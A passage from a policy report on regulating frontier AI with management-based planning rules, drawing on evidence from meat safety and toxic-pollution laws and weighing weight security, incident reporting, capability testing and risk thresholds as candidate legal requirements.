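According to Coglianese and Lazer, officials should regulate the result if they can measure it cheaply. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe a method. A planning rule makes most sense when the result is hard to measure and companies differ widely or change quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions, the second because its technology changes quickly, even though the developers resemble one another.

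The next decision is whether to require only a plan or also require the company to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer answer this with a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without a law, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero.

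| Expected gain from planning, E(M) − C | Gain from carrying out the plan, M | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Nothing |
| Negative | Positive | Planning |
| Positive | Negative | Carrying out the plan |
| Negative | Negative | Both |

They think the last case is probably the most common. A food company, for example, gains little from extra precautions if nobody can trace an illness to its factory.

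Making companies carry out their plans can discourage them from planning at all. In an example adapted from Coglianese and Lazer, planning costs $50,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a change that would earn the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company plans. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a danger that the regulator will make the company fix at a cost of $2 million. The company now expects to lose $100,000, plus the $50,000 spent on planning, so it will plan only if it expects a penalty of more than $150,000 for not doing so.

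An AI developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position, because a bad result could delay a valuable product. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its own framework but lets it choose the tests, and therefore how thoroughly to search for those abilities.

### Evidence from food and factories

In the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants had to start analysing where contamination could enter their process, setting limits at the critical points and recording whether they met those limits. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

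The meat nevertheless became safer. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella became about 10 to 60 per cent less common, depending on the product, and that illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. So a planning rule may do some good even where most of the plans are defective. But these are comparisons over time, with no control group of plants exempt from the rule. The department had also introduced limits on Salmonella itself, which may account for part of the fall.

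Pollution laws allow a better comparison, because some states required factories to plan and others did not. Fourteen states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares how toxic releases changed at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

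Massachusetts reported that the use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and gave its planning law part of the credit. The law required factories only to write a plan, yet about 80 per cent of the factories in one survey had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. However, several neighbouring states without comparable laws also reduced their toxic emissions faster than average, so some of the improvement under the compulsory laws might have happened without compulsion.

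*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses data that factories themselves reported to a federal inventory. According to the paper, better monitoring by regulators could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The benefit of planning may also shrink with time, since a factory will usually find the cheapest savings in its first plan, and later plans may repeat earlier ones.

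In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude from several studies of this kind that management-based strategies can improve results, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. Legislators have less choice with frontier AI, because they have no established method to prescribe and no agreed way to measure the result.

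### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that legislators start regulating frontier AI with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently hire people who can judge the developers' work. More specific rules would follow as good practices emerged.

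They want some requirements to start out more specific than others. They examined nine safety practices, asking among other things how well experts understood the risk and how often a rule would need updating. They concluded that reporting duties could already be quite specific and that security rules should be moderately specific. In their view, duties to test models should stay general even in voluntary standards, because a standards committee knows less than the developers about how to draw out a model's capabilities.

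The proposal assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's safety methods more easily than they can write their own. Food inspection shows that judging can be hard too. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all their plans could take up to five more years. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could study each framework closely, or even approve it in advance, but only if it had the experts.

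Another assumption is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues concede that this could support either principles or precise rules, because companies might abuse the freedom a principle gives them or obey a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to deal with the abuse of principles, so principles without oversight would be a different and much weaker proposal.

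American nuclear regulation began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after detailed requirements had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. This history suggests that detailed rules are not necessarily mature ones. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators started out knowing less than the companies, which is a good reason not to begin with detailed rules.

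The proposal also does not say who decides when good practices have emerged. OSHA's exposure limits became permanent because nobody had to reconsider them by a set date. A law that starts with principles could likewise stay vague for decades, especially if the companies it covers prefer that. A legislature could require the regulator to report every two years on which duties are ready for a specific rule and why the others are not.

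### What has happened since the proposal

Most American legislators have so far adopted the flexible duties without the close oversight. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine state bills, company commitments and other frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. Illinois kept the mandatory outside checks that California and New York dropped, so its law is closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed.

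Other researchers want common technical standards sooner, though they do not address the proposal directly. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a machine-readable label for each AI system, with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. To avoid rigid rules, they would divide the standard into versioned modules, so that a committee could replace one without rewriting the rest. This would make updates easier, but a version number is not evidence that a measure is valid. The label would also do little about catastrophic risks, which need measures that nobody has yet agreed on.

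*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) examines attempts to align rules and technology in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. One of its lessons is to establish definitions and measurement standards early, which can be done while leaving the choice of safety method open. If developers describe their tests in the same terms, regulators can compare the results before deciding which tests to require.

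### Four questions for four AI practices

The history of boilers, workplaces and the other cases suggests four questions to ask before making a practice compulsory. Would two competent assessors agree on whether a company follows it? Is there evidence that it reduces harm? How fast does the practice change? Could a company use another method and show that it is at least as safe? This test is original to this report, and nobody has checked whether it would have predicted which earlier standards worked. The answers below are judgments about frontier AI in late 2026.

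| Practice | Would assessors agree? | Evidence that it reduces harm | Speed of change | Equivalent route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Mostly, on basic controls | Reasonable for ordinary security, thin for AI | Moderate | Workable |
| Reporting incidents | Yes on deadlines, less on what counts | Indirect | Slow | Workable |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Often not | Depends on what follows the test | Fast | Hard to judge |
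| Setting risk thresholds | No | Very little | Fast | Needs an agreed measure of risk |

Many governments and companies already accept some version of these practices, but this is weaker evidence of maturity than it looks. CSIS points out that the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups helped to shape many of the frameworks, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the practices work.

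**Securing model weights.** Eight of the nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison call for security measures. An assessor can check who is able to copy the weights and whether the company logs each attempt, much as assessors check the Pentagon's 110 requirements. Assessors would find it harder to tell whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service, or how well they would work against attacks specific to AI. Wasi and colleagues describe the aims of ISO 27001, an international standard on managing information security, as relatively stable. They argue that it is a poor model for governing how an AI system behaves, since a new prompt may produce behaviour that nobody saw during certification. Protecting weights from theft is closer to the problem the standard was written for. Legislators could therefore require basic controls now, accept equivalent ones, and leave defences against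 newer attacks to each developer's plan.

Of the four practices, incident reporting is the readiest for a specific rule. Assessors will agree on whether a report arrived within 15 days, though they may disagree about whether the event was serious enough to report. California's definition was narrow enough to leave out the attack on Hugging Face. The laws and bills also differ more than they need to. Illinois follows California's deadlines, while a Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report. The European code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. There is little direct evidence that reports prevent harm, and they can do so only if somebody reads them and warns others. But reporting is a small burden, a badly chosen deadline is easy to correct, and a state can accept a report made to the federal government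 instead of requiring its own.

Testers may disagree about whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities because the result depends on how skilfully they prompt it and which tools they give it. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that testing was still more art than science. CSIS reports that a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Outside testing has since become more practical. By June 2026 five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had agreed to let a federal centre evaluate models before release.

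Even a perfect test reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. A law that required testing but allowed release whatever the result would rely on developers to make that choice themselves. For now, legislators could require developers to test, describe their methods and give an outside tester enough access to try other methods. Naming one test would be premature, because a company could train its model to pass it. The European code already requires outside evaluation but excuses a developer whose model is similar to one considered safe enough, or who cannot find suitable experts. The first exception is a kind of equivalent route to compliance, and its value depends on how well anyone can judge similarity.

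A risk threshold may describe a dangerous ability or an acceptable amount of risk, and experts disagree about both. American laws define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, but that definition does not establish how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop. An equivalence provision cannot help much, because a company would need a common way to measure risk to show that its threshold is as safe as another, and no such measure exists.

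It is therefore too early to write a numerical limit on catastrophic risk into law. The usual reason for leaving a decision to developers is that they know more about the technology, but that knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept. A regulator could require each developer to publish the level of risk it accepts and the evidence that its model stays below it, and could refuse a level it considers too high. The estimates would be rough, but the public would at least know how much risk the company was asking it to accept.
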